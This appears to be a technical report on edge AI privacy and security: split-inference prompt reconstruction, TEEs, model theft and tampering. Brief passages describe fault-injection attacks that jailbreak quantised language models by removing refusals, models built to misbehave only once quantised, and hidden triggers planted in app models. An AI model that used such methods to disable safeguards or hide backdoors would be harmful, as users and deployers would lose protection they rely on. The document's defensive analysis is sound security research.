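Factories need measurements from ordinary work to choose between these sites, because the evidence so far comes from calculations, simulations and short laboratory trials. A factory could run the same robots and tasks for several months with the model on board, on a local server and split between the two. For each movement, it would record the age of the image the model used. The slowest call in a thousand matters more than the average, since a robot that calls the model twice a second makes a thousand calls in just over eight minutes.

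The factory should also record dropped objects, emergency stops, near misses, battery changes and repair costs. The trial should include busy shifts and planned tests in which engineers slow or cut the link without warning the robots' operators. If the local server saves money and the robots stay safe during those tests, the case for a large GPU on every robot is weak. If a robot becomes unsafe when the link slows, its fast control should run on board, even if that shortens battery life.

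## Whether local and split inference keep data private

"Edge AI is private" can describe three arrangements, each of which keeps the data from different people. The request may stay on the device, travel encrypted to a server, or travel to another machine as activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes.

### Requests that never leave the device

Running the whole model locally keeps the request off the network and away from the provider, but the device keeps traces of it. An app may save the conversation, copy it to an online backup or include part of it in a crash report. Many devices also send their makers telemetry (data about their use and condition). In 2025, researchers found that a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree did this. Switching a phone to flight mode shows whether the model needs a server, but not what the app will upload when the connection returns.

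A flaw that Microsoft (2025) named Sploitlight exposed such traces on Macs. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, stored files on the Mac that included precise locations and details of photos and videos. macOS normally stops apps from reading protected files without permission, but a malicious app could get round this through plug-ins for Spotlight, the system's search tool. The attack needed only the stored files and didn't involve the AI model. Apple fixed the flaw in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Sploitlight*.

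A program can also learn what a local model writes without reading any files. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs on the same processor share. By timing its own memory accesses, one program can infer which data another has just used. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that used this timing to reconstruct a local model's answers and users' prompts. The reconstructed answers were 94.8 percent similar to the originals when compared letter by letter, and the reconstructed prompts were 98 percent similar in meaning.

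Earlier cache attacks depended on particular settings or model designs. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the lookup that every language model needs to turn each generated token into text. The attack needs no administrator rights and works on default installations, including the agent software OpenClaw. However, the user must first run the attacker's program, perhaps as a plug-in for a code editor, and that program must share a processor core with the model. Sharing a core requires a feature that is common in PCs but rare in phones. Turning the feature off can reduce the machine's performance by 25 to 35 percent.

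An attacker with physical access to a device may not need any software on it to learn what a model is writing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They used the processor's electromagnetic emissions to identify, with 97.2 percent accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", the model was writing. For words they had not recorded in advance, the correct token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67 percent of cases.

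The laboratory conditions helped the attack. The researchers recorded 2,415 traces for each word, held the processor at a fixed speed and made the model write the word at the same point in every answer. For a hospital, the attack is a greater concern on an unattended kiosk than on a doctor's phone.

### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

When a request goes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), four steps protect it:

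1. The phone obtains an attestation, a signed proof of which software the server is running, and accepts only software that Apple has approved.
2. The phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. According to Converge Digest, anonymous credentials and relays make it harder to link the request to the user.
3. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the phone.
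4. The server discards the request, which leaves no log for an employee or a thief to read later.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also requires that administrators have no special access that would let them look inside a running server, and that attackers be unable to single out one person's requests.

Outsiders can check some of this. Apple publishes the compiled server software, and *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a test environment open to anyone. Because phones send requests only to servers running approved software, Apple cannot secretly install a different version. It could approve a version that copied requests, but it would have to publish that version too, and a researcher might notice.

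### What changed in Google Cloud

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. It now also runs in Google Cloud, on machines that combine Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. The GPUs include Confidential Computing, Nvidia's form of trusted execution environment (TEE).

Apple no longer controls the building or makes the chips, so it added protections against tampering:

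- A permanent record lists every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored server.
- For parts that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who compromises one vendor still cannot forge the proof.
- A separate protected virtual machine, with no contact with outside input, holds the keys.
- The system frequently restarts the software that handles requests from many users, so an intruder has less time to exploit it.

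A user still has to trust Apple not to approve malicious software or weaken the phone's own checks. The user also depends on Nvidia, Intel and Google to have built chips without serious flaws, and on researchers to keep inspecting new versions. Apple does not rely on TEEs alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. People with physical access to a server have more ways to attack a TEE.

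In June Apple said that the Google version would gain its full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. In July InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide was due later in the year. Early users therefore had to take some of the protections on trust.

### Why activations are not encryption

Split inference sends a server activations instead of text. Unlike encrypted text, activations aren't protected by a secret key that the server's owner lacks. The device computes them with the model's weights, which the owner usually knows because it supplied the model.

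A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model represents "asthma" by the numbers (3, 4) and "migraine" by (4, 2). The device runs one layer, which turns any pair (a, b) into two new numbers:

first number = 2a + b

second number = a + 3b

For "asthma", the device sends (10, 15). The server has both formulas, so it solves 2a + b = 10 and a + 3b = 15 and gets a = 3 and b = 4. It then looks up (3, 4) in the model's vocabulary and finds "asthma".

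Adding a little noise does not help. If the device sends (10.4, 14.8), the server's solution is (3.28, 3.84), which is still much closer to "asthma" than to "migraine". The device would have to add enough noise to make the two words hard to tell apart, and the rest of the model might then confuse them.

Real layers are nonlinear, so an attacker cannot solve for the input directly. Instead, the attacker guesses the input, runs the guess through the same layers and compares the result with the activations the device sent. Software adjusts the guess thousands of times until the result nearly matches those activations, then picks the token closest to the guess at each position.

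Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested whether split inference hides a user's text from the server. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and ran the first five blocks of layers on the user's side. The server, acting as the attacker, knew all the weights and recovered more than 99 percent of the tokens, both in general questions and in patients' messages to doctors. Recovering each general question took about seven minutes on one gaming graphics card. At that speed, reading everyone's requests would be expensive, but an attacker could still read those of a chosen person.

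### Whether a deeper split helps

Running more layers on the device makes the activations more abstract, but they still reveal the text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, scoring 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing tokens. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) moved the split in Llama-2-7B from layer 4 to layer 16 of 32. Recovery of medical text fell only from 84.7 to 81.1 percent, although the device ran four times as many layers.

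Even the last layer gives little protection. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) advises treating its activations as no less sensitive than the original text. Some designs also keep the final layers on the device so that the server never sees the finished answer. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker can reconstruct both prompts and answers in split systems.

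Recovery varies with the text. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), the same attack on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, recovered about 63 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia articles and 65 percent of those in computer code. It recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, presumably because such notes are repetitive. Hospitals and insurers use many templated forms, so low recovery on ordinary prose would not show that their data is safe.

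### When strangers run the layers

In volunteer or peer-to-peer inference, a chain of strangers' machines acts as the server. Petals, a well-known system of this type, runs the first few layers on the user's computer and sends the activations to volunteers, who run the rest. A volunteer may not know the weights of the layers on other machines, so the guess-and-compare attack no longer works directly.

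*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) describes an attack that recovered prompts from activations on a private copy of Petals. Anyone who volunteers a machine to Petals can also use the system. The attacker sent known text through it, recorded the activations that reached its own machine, and trained a small model to turn activations back into tokens. This works because the activations at each position depend mostly on the token at that position.

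The attack recovered more than 90 percent of tokens from models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. When the researchers limited how much text the attacker could send, accuracy was still above 50 percent in most cases. Luo and colleagues consider 40 percent enough to reveal the main ideas of a prompt. Adding volunteers to the chain increases the risk, because each one receives activations.

### Checking that strangers ran the right model

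A volunteer can also cheat by running a smaller model or altering the result. The simplest check is to send the same activations to two volunteers and compare their answers. This doubles the computation, exposes the data to another volunteer and fails if the two are working together. The user also has to accept small differences between the answers, because chips round numbers differently.

The user's own computer can instead repeat a few randomly chosen steps. If a volunteer falsifies one step in ten and the user checks 20, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A volunteer who alters only one important answer will probably go undetected.

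A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s makes it cheap to check every multiplication. In the example above, a volunteer who receives (3, 4) should return (10, 15). The user secretly picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the two formulas into one:

1 × (2a + b) + 2 × (a + 3b) = 4a + 7b

For (3, 4), this gives 12 + 28 = 40. Combining the volunteer's answer in the same way gives 1 × 10 + 2 × 15 = 40, so the answer passes. If the volunteer had returned (10, 14), the total would have been 38 and the answer would have failed. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full calculation takes about 16.8 million multiplications and the check about 8,200.

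The user needs the correct weights only once, to prepare the combined formula. The volunteer has to return the result of every multiplication, and the user's computer must do the steps in between. Over a home internet connection, sending those results could take longer than the inference. Attestation avoids this if the volunteer's machine has a TEE, but many home computers lack one that can protect a GPU. The volunteer could also supply a cryptographic proof that the calculation is correct, though producing one takes far more computation than running the layer.

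Of these checks, only the TEE protects privacy. A volunteer who runs the right layers can still save the activations and reconstruct the prompt from them later.

### What the defences cost

Noorbakhsh and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-2-7B, split after four layers. They measured the damage to the model by its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 17 is about the same uncertainty as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens.

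| Defence | Medical tokens recovered | Perplexity, medical | Legal tokens recovered | Perplexity, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 | 94.7% | 10.0 |
| Weak noise | 68.7% | 21.4 | 89.4% | 12.3 |
| Strong noise | 26.7% | 4,222 | 56.2% | 903 |
| Privacy adapters | 51.0% | 60.1 | 51.2% | 11.9 |

As noise increases, the model's answers become useless before the prompt is protected. In one of Fan and Wang's examples, a user asked why some people enjoy being scared, and the model's reply discussed the profitability of an investment.

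The privacy adapters are small added layers that compress the activations into fewer numbers. In the two-word example, sending only the first number would hide the word, since it is 10 for both "asthma" and "migraine". The adapters added 5.6 to 8.4 percent to the response time when the user's device was a small Jetson computer. They work fairly well on legal text, but on medical text the perplexity more than triples.

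Recovering half the tokens can still reveal a lot. From a protected airline review, the attacker recovered the airline's name and most of the opinion but not the route. A defence can also look stronger than it is if its designers test it only against the attacker used to train it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that another type of adapter seemed to cut recovery to about 50 percent, but a newly trained attacker recovered over 85 percent.

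Fan and Wang's own defence removes the activations that matter most for reconstruction. On Qwen3-30B, raising its strength from the lowest setting to the middle one cut the share of correct tokens in the attacker's reconstruction from 93 to 48 percent, but it also lowered answer quality from 3.75 to 2.73 out of 4. The defence took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card. It would take much longer on a phone, and split inference is meant to reduce the phone's computation.

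Cryptographic methods let a server compute on encrypted numbers without reading them. They offer the strongest secrecy but are slow. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite 14 minutes per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, so a 200-token answer would take almost two days.

A TEE avoids the loss of quality and most of the delay, because the chip decrypts the request and then does ordinary arithmetic. The operator needs suitable chips, and the user has to trust the chipmakers. Google has begun to offer protected machines with cheaper Nvidia GPUs, though in July InfoQ described them as a preview.

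### Which privacy claims hold

| Arrangement | What the user can reasonably expect | Who might still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully local | The provider receives nothing, if the app sends no history or telemetry | Someone with access to the device, or a malicious program on it |
| Encrypted request to an attested server | The operator's staff cannot read the request, and the server keeps no copy | Someone who defeats the TEE, or gets harmful software approved without anyone noticing |
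| Split between a device and an ordinary server | The server does not receive the prompt as plain text | The server's operator, by reconstruction |
| Split among volunteers | No volunteer receives the prompt as plain text | Any volunteer who runs a layer |

For sensitive data, a fully local model is the best choice when it is good enough for the task and the device is well protected. An attested server is the next best choice. Splitting a model can still make sense when no single machine has enough memory, but it is a poor way to protect privacy. If the server has a TEE that the user trusts, the device can send it the whole request encrypted instead of splitting the model. That would probably be faster too, as it was in Wu and colleagues' test.

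## Whether a model can be protected on hardware an attacker holds

A model's owner may worry that someone will copy the weights or change how the model behaves. Both are easier when the attacker holds the device, because they can work on it without interruption or a time limit. Compressing a model to fit on the device can also change its behaviour by weakening its safeguards, even if no one attacks it.

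### Copying the weights

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. An app that runs its own model has to include the weights, and anyone can download the app and unpack it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an early survey of the problem, found 1,468 mobile apps that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41 percent) stored the models without any protection.

Encrypting the model file protects it only until the app starts, because the processor needs readable weights to run the model. The same study extracted 18 different models by analysing apps as they ran. Developers often reuse models, so extracting those 18 affected 347 apps.

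A larger study in 2024 extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. A thief can use a stolen model without understanding it. One tool from 2024 finds the parts of an app that prepare the model's input and reuses them together with the model. It worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

These results mostly concern apps with small models for narrow tasks such as recognising faces. Only five of the 44 defence papers deal with language models. The figures are therefore good evidence of app developers' habits, but they only weakly indicate how well a phone maker protects the language model built into its operating system.

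### Watching and imitating a model

An attacker who cannot read the weights may still learn something from side channels such as the timing of the computation. The review's two side-channel studies recovered a model's architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers, but not its weights. One identified the architecture from timing records on a phone's graphics chip with 97 to 100 percent accuracy. The other used traces in a shared cache and made later theft up to 5.8 times more effective. Tsiatsikas and colleagues caution that reading models from memory or through side channels works on test systems but often fails on real apps.

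The review's conclusion makes a stronger claim, that every category of attack includes one that is at least 93 percent effective. But for attacks that disrupt a service, the highest figure in the review's own summary is 21 percent, and that figure measures extra battery drain, not success rate.

A thief can also use distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first using only its answers. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the thief uses the model in the ordinary way. Anthropic detected such campaigns against Claude by comparing thousands of accounts, which nobody can do for a model that runs offline. Memory limits a 3-billion-weight model on a phone to 46 tokens a second, enough for about 13,000 answers of 300 tokens a day. At that rate, a hundred phones on chargers could collect 16 million answers, the number of exchanges Anthropic counted, in 12 days. Heat would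 slow the phones down, and a copy of a small model is worth less than a copy of Claude.

### Running a language model inside TrustZone

Most phones already contain a trusted execution environment (TEE) called TrustZone, designed by the chip company Arm. It divides the phone into an ordinary side, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure side with its own memory. The secure side usually handles small tasks such as guarding keys. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, describe a way to run a whole language model there:

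1. The device keeps the weights encrypted in flash storage, and only the model program on the secure side can use the key.
2. When a request arrives, the ordinary operating system frees a block of memory and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. TrustZone closes that block to the ordinary side, and the secure side decrypts the weights there.
4. The model starts work on its first layers while later layers are still loading. This is possible because it always uses the layers in the same order.
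5. The device's AI accelerator does most of the arithmetic. The ordinary side decides when each job runs, but a small driver on the secure side checks the job and locks the accelerator before it starts.
6. After the answer, the secure side erases the weights and returns the memory, starting with the last layers. If there is room, it keeps the first layers for the next request.

The overlap in step 4 and the accelerator in step 5 make the system usable. Without them, a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights took 11.6 seconds to prepare and then 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76 to 91 percent in tests with realistic prompts.

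How much protection slows a model depends on what it is compared with. Against an unprotected model that also loads from flash, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to arrive, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. Against an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead for the first token reached 8.5 times in the worst case, but was only 13 to 19 percent for prompts of 512 tokens, because reading a long prompt takes long enough to hide the loading. The delay is acceptable for a feature that people use a few times a day. An assistant that gives short replies all day would have to keep more of the model in secure memory, which leaves less memory for other apps.

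Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a small circuit board with 16 gigabytes of memory, not on a commercial phone. Their method, TZ-LLM, also suits Apple's 20-billion-weight model poorly, because it would load all the model's experts rather than only those a request needs.

TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks on memory, which is its most important exclusion for a stolen device. TrustZone blocks ordinary software from the secure memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, so someone who can read the memory chips directly gets readable weights. The paper expects future Arm hardware to solve this with memory encryption. It also excludes side channels and attacks that only stop the service. On the secure side, TZ-LLM trusts the operating system, the accelerator's driver and the program that runs the model, but not the other programs there.

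Within those limits, the design should stop both a malicious app and an owner who has taken control of the phone's operating system from copying the weights. Such attackers could otherwise steal models cheaply and in large numbers. A laboratory with one phone and the right equipment remains a threat, because it needs to extract the weights only once to publish them.

### Sharing the work with a GPU the TEE does not trust

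On a PC, the fastest chip is usually a GPU outside the TEE. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) divides the model between the two. SGX, a TEE in an Intel processor, handles the sensitive parts, and the GPU does other work on disguised data. In the paper's test, the GPU alone produced 17.4 tokens a second, the TEE alone 1.8 and the combination 8.4.

SecureInfer cuts speed by about half, while TZ-LLM cuts it by a few percent once the answer has begun. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ. SecureInfer ran on a powerful desktop computer with a model cut down to four layers, so its speeds do not show how a full model would run. The paper is also inconsistent about which parts run where. In the abstract, the non-linear steps, which come between the matrix multiplications, run in the TEE, but in the detailed table some of them run on the GPU.

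The security test covered fewer kinds of attack than SecureInfer is designed to stop. The simulated thief only asked the model questions and imitated its answers. SecureInfer also altered those answers slightly, and the imitation then matched 56.4 percent of the original's tokens. The test did not include a thief who owns the computer and can study everything that passes through the GPU.

Other researchers did test it on similar designs, with bad results. In these designs, the TEE disguises the weights, the GPU multiplies with the disguised version, and the TEE corrects the result. The best disguise would add fresh random numbers to every weight, but the TEE would then have to calculate their effect, which takes as much work as the multiplication that was handed to the GPU. Designers therefore use disguises that need less computation, such as shuffling the columns of a weight table or multiplying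 each column by a secret number.

Such a disguise leaves the ratios between weights visible. If a column contains the weights 3 and 4 and the secret multiplier is 2, the GPU receives 6 and 8, which have the same ratio. Many companies start from a public model and adjust it with their own data, so the public version may contain a column such as 3.1 and 3.9, which has almost the same ratio. An attacker can use this resemblance to match the disguised column to the public one.

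Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, defeated five published schemes with one attack that exploits this kind of resemblance. The stolen copies averaged 90.5 percent accuracy on the models' tasks, compared with 91.1 percent for the originals. Copies built from the public model and a little task data, without the disguised weights, reached only 62.5 percent. The disguises therefore protected almost nothing of value. Changing the secret numbers more often can even help the attacker, who then has several disguised versions of the same weights to compare.

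The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks sorted texts or images into categories. The attack also assumes that the thief can identify the public model. A company that trained its own model from scratch would give the thief less to compare. Still, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another way to break ArrowCloak, the strongest of the five schemes, without training data or answers from the stolen model.

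To save time, some designs that add random noise prepare a small stock of it in advance and mix new noise from that stock. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that an attacker who observes enough of these mixtures can work out what they have in common. They recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, without breaking into the TEE.

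Zhou and colleagues did not test SecureInfer, so it may resist their attack. But its designers faced the same choice between speed and fresh randomness, so buyers have reason to want a test in which the attacker controls the GPU. A GPU with its own TEE avoids the problem because it can work on the real weights in protected memory, but few consumer devices have such a GPU.

### When someone opens the server

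Server TEEs protect data better than TrustZone does because they encrypt what the processor writes to memory. In 2025, university researchers showed with two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that this encryption is not enough against someone who can open the machine. Both attacks place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. They exploit the way the affected Intel and AMD products produce the same ciphertext each time the same data is written to the same memory address.

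Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts and worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on the newer DDR5. It also exposed keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could convince a remote customer that an unprotected machine was protected. This threatens protected Nvidia GPUs too, since their users also rely on the processor's attestation.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Their documents support this, but the exclusion may surprise customers, because the Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model includes monitoring the wires between chips.

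Physical attacks on server trusted execution environments (TEEs) matter more at the edge than in a large data centre. An intruder needs time alone with an open server, which is much easier to get at an unstaffed cell site than in a building with guards and cameras. An operator that relies on TEEs at such a site needs a server case that detects when it is opened, and a way to stop trusting the server when that happens. Apple's two-vendor attestation is another useful defence.

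### Changing the model

Someone who holds a device can often tamper with its model by replacing the file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2021 study that added a hidden trigger to the models of 54 of 116 Android apps. The altered models worked normally until the trigger appeared. A 2023 attack changed only the code that prepares images for the model, and it succeeded in 82 percent of 320 apps. A digital signature can reveal both kinds of change if the device checks the app's code as well as the model and the attacker cannot disable the check.

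When a GPU outside the TEE does the arithmetic, the TEE also has to check the GPU's results. Some designs hide test computations with known results among the real ones. Saini and colleagues showed that two such systems, Soter and TSQP, build their tests from a small, fixed set, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

An attacker who only shares a machine with a model can change the model in memory without altering its files. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can disturb a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, a fault called Rowhammer. A signature check at load time does not detect later changes in memory.

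In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause such faults in the memory of a separate Nvidia GPU. They produced eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card and used them against five image-recognition models. One flip in the worst position cut average accuracy from 71 percent to 0.08 percent, about the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. A flip in a harmless position changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

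### Why one bit can matter so much

The difference comes from how computers write numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation: one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the digits, called the mantissa. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

value = ± (1 + mantissa ÷ 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The weight 0.4375 equals 1.75 × 2⁻², so its stored exponent is 13, or 01101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the exponent becomes 11101, or 29. The weight is then 1.75 × 2¹⁴ = 28,672, which is 65,536 times too large, and its term overwhelms the others in the layer's sum.

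A bit flip cannot make a 4-bit weight grow like that, because the stored whole number stays within the small range that four bits allow. With the step of 0.1 used earlier, the weight therefore stays small too.

| Stored value | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4375 in 16-bit floating point | Last mantissa bit | 0.4377 |
| 0.4375 in 16-bit floating point | First mantissa bit | 0.3125 |
| 0.4375 in 16-bit floating point | First exponent bit | 28,672 |
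| 0.4 as a 4-bit whole number | Last bit | 0.5 |
| 0.4 as a 4-bit whole number | First bit | −0.4 |
| Step of 0.1 in 16-bit floating point | First exponent bit | About 6,550 |

The last row shows that quantisation does not remove the danger. Many 4-bit formats store a single step size for a whole group of weights, as a 16-bit floating-point number. If the step size jumps to 6,550, a weight of 0.4 becomes about 26,200, and the other weights in the group grow by the same factor.

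Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that quantised models are more vulnerable to bit flips. They compare a 4-bit weight, where one flip can reverse the sign, with a mantissa bit in a 32-bit number, where a flip hardly matters. But this pairs a damaging bit in one format with a harmless bit in the other. A flip in the 32-bit number's exponent can do far more damage than one in the 4-bit weight.

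Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, simulated carefully chosen changes to the weights of language models that made them stop refusing harmful requests. Models in 16-bit floating point were easier to jailbreak this way than 8-bit versions. Such precise changes are much harder to make in real memory, but they would be harder to notice than the damage GPUHammer causes, because the model would still seem to work.

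GPUHammer works only if the attacker can run a program on the same GPU as the victim, the victim's data is in the right part of memory, and error correction is off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. On the A6000, error correction repairs single flips, slows AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory. That is a small loss for a network operator that rents one GPU to several customers. Giving each customer a separate GPU also prevents the attack.

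### Whether compression weakens a model's refusals

Huang and colleagues claim that the techniques used to fit a language model onto a small device also make it less safe, which they call the "security-efficiency paradox". Rounding the weights adds a small error in every layer, and they expect these errors to build up until the model answers a harmful prompt that the original would have refused. They also argue that pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, can delete the ones responsible for refusals.

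One study tested six small models at full precision and at 4 bits. Each model received ten harmful prompts, and any answer that was not a clear refusal counted as a failure. The study measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Its combined score rises with accuracy, refusals and privacy, and falls with energy use, memory use and delay.

| Model | Refusals out of 10, full precision → 4 bits | MMLU accuracy, full precision → 4 bits | Combined score, full precision → 4 bits |
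|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 → 3 | 68.9% → 67.1% | 0.03 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 → 10 | 59.5% → 57.5% | 1.57 → 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 → 8 | 57.3% → 56.4% | 1.03 → 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 9 → 9 | 47.9% → 43.8% | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 → 8 | 59.9% → 59.9% | 0.98 → 0.73 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 9 → 10 | 65.9% → 63.9% | 0.37 → 0.62 |

These results do not support the general claim. The models refused 47 of 60 prompts at full precision and 48 of 60 at 4 bits. Refusals rose in two models, fell in one and stayed level in three. Phi-3.5-mini refused very few prompts both before and after quantisation, so quantisation cannot be the cause of its low refusal rate.

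Ten prompts are also too few to detect anything but a very large drop in refusals. A model that refuses 90 percent of such prompts in the long run will refuse all ten about 35 percent of the time, and eight or fewer about 26 percent of the time, so a change of one refusal can't be distinguished from chance.

The Llama comparison is also flawed because its "full precision" version was already a 4-bit model. Its combined score still fell by a quarter, mainly because the second run was slower, so the score can change substantially even when the model does not. The five models that did change all needed less memory, but four of them produced tokens more slowly. The experiment did not test pruning.

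The paradox may still be real in some cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested several common quantisation methods on standard safety benchmarks and found that quantisation could weaken a model's refusals, which extra training could largely restore. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, found that 4-bit models kept most of the original's trustworthiness on a broader set of tests, while 3-bit models and heavily pruned ones lost much more. The method and degree of compression both matter, so it is hard to judge whether a model is safe from knowing only that it is quantised.

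*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated that a developer can also build a model to misbehave only after quantisation. Quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. With a step of 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. A model that behaves well at full precision can therefore become harmful when a user quantises it. A safety test of the original file would miss this, so whoever deploys the model has to test the quantised version that will run.

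Lost refusals mainly affect ordinary users and the companies that serve them, since a criminal who has the weights can simply retrain the model.

### What outsiders with the device should test

Designers usually choose which attacks to test their protections against, and their choices are a poor guide to what a thief will try. Independent teams should buy the same phones, robots and small servers as customers and attack them without the maker's help. They could start with an ordinary malicious app, then work with full control of the operating system, and finally open the device and use laboratory equipment on it. Makers would have to promise not to sue the teams.

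The reports should describe how useful the stolen copy is, since a thief can profit from an imperfect one. Zhou and colleagues' comparison offers a good measure. Without the disguised weights, a thief got 62.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.1 percent for the original. A copy with 90.5 percent accuracy therefore captured about 98 percent of the advantage the owner was trying to protect. A defence that kept that share near zero after a month of attacks by a skilled team would deserve some trust.

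To test protection against tampering, testers should change the model both in its stored file and in memory, then record whether the device detects the change, how long that takes and what the device does next. Detecting a damaged model is of little use if the robot running it keeps moving.

Measuring refusals requires larger tests than Huang's. Testers need about 200 harmful prompts for each version of the model to reliably detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 percent. They should also include harmless requests, because a model that compression has made useless may refuse everything and get a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

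## How shared chips, software and models spread one flaw

A flaw in a component that many products share can let an attacker into all of them. Phones, robots, factory servers and telecom sites increasingly use the same chip families, drivers (the programs through which an operating system controls a chip), inference software and open models. Sharing these components makes products cheaper and quicker to build, but it can also put the same flaw into machines with otherwise unrelated owners.

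### From the chip to the application

| Layer | Shared component | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Factory servers that control robots, telecom operators' edge sites |
| Driver | Qualcomm's graphics driver | Phones, robots, cars, 5G equipment for home internet |
| Inference software | llama.cpp | Phones, laptops, businesses' own servers |
| Model | Alibaba's Qwen models | Phones, servers, robots |
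| Application | LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software | Robots and the servers that send them movements |

Adamopoulos and colleagues used the Nvidia GPU to serve robots, and IEEE ComSoc gives it as an example of AI grid hardware. Some robot models are built on Qwen, including VLA-0, which Xu tested.

A developer who tries to avoid a supplier may still end up using its software. Huq and Reyes's *Agentic Edge AI* compares building robots and other edge devices with Nvidia's tools and with open-source alternatives. With either approach, developers can train a model in PyTorch, connect it to the robot through the Robot Operating System and speed it up with Nvidia's TensorRT.

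### One driver in phones, drones and robots

In December 2025, Google's Android security team reported a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics driver. A number in a memory calculation could grow too large for its storage space, which could let a malicious program corrupt the device's memory. Qualcomm's *March 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) lists products for phones, watches, cars, drones, robots and 5G home internet among those affected. CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* (2026) puts the total at 234 chipsets.

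Google warned that attackers might already be using the flaw against selected targets. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 3 March, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Qualcomm security advisory* (2026).

The danger differs between products because the attacker must first run a program on the device. Phone owners often install apps, but a robot might run only software its maker chose.

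Qualcomm told CyberScoop that its customers had the fix in January. It published the flaw on 2 March, 74 days after Google reported it. Each device maker still had to adapt the fix and release it on its own schedule, so Qualcomm's dates do not show when any particular phone or robot received the fix. Qualcomm refers owners to the maker for the status of their device.

### The same mistake in one server after another

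Many AI programs use Python, which has a format called pickle for saving data and sending it between programs. A pickle file can also contain instructions, which Python may carry out while loading it. If a server accepts pickle data from the network without checking the sender, anyone who can reach the server can run commands on it.

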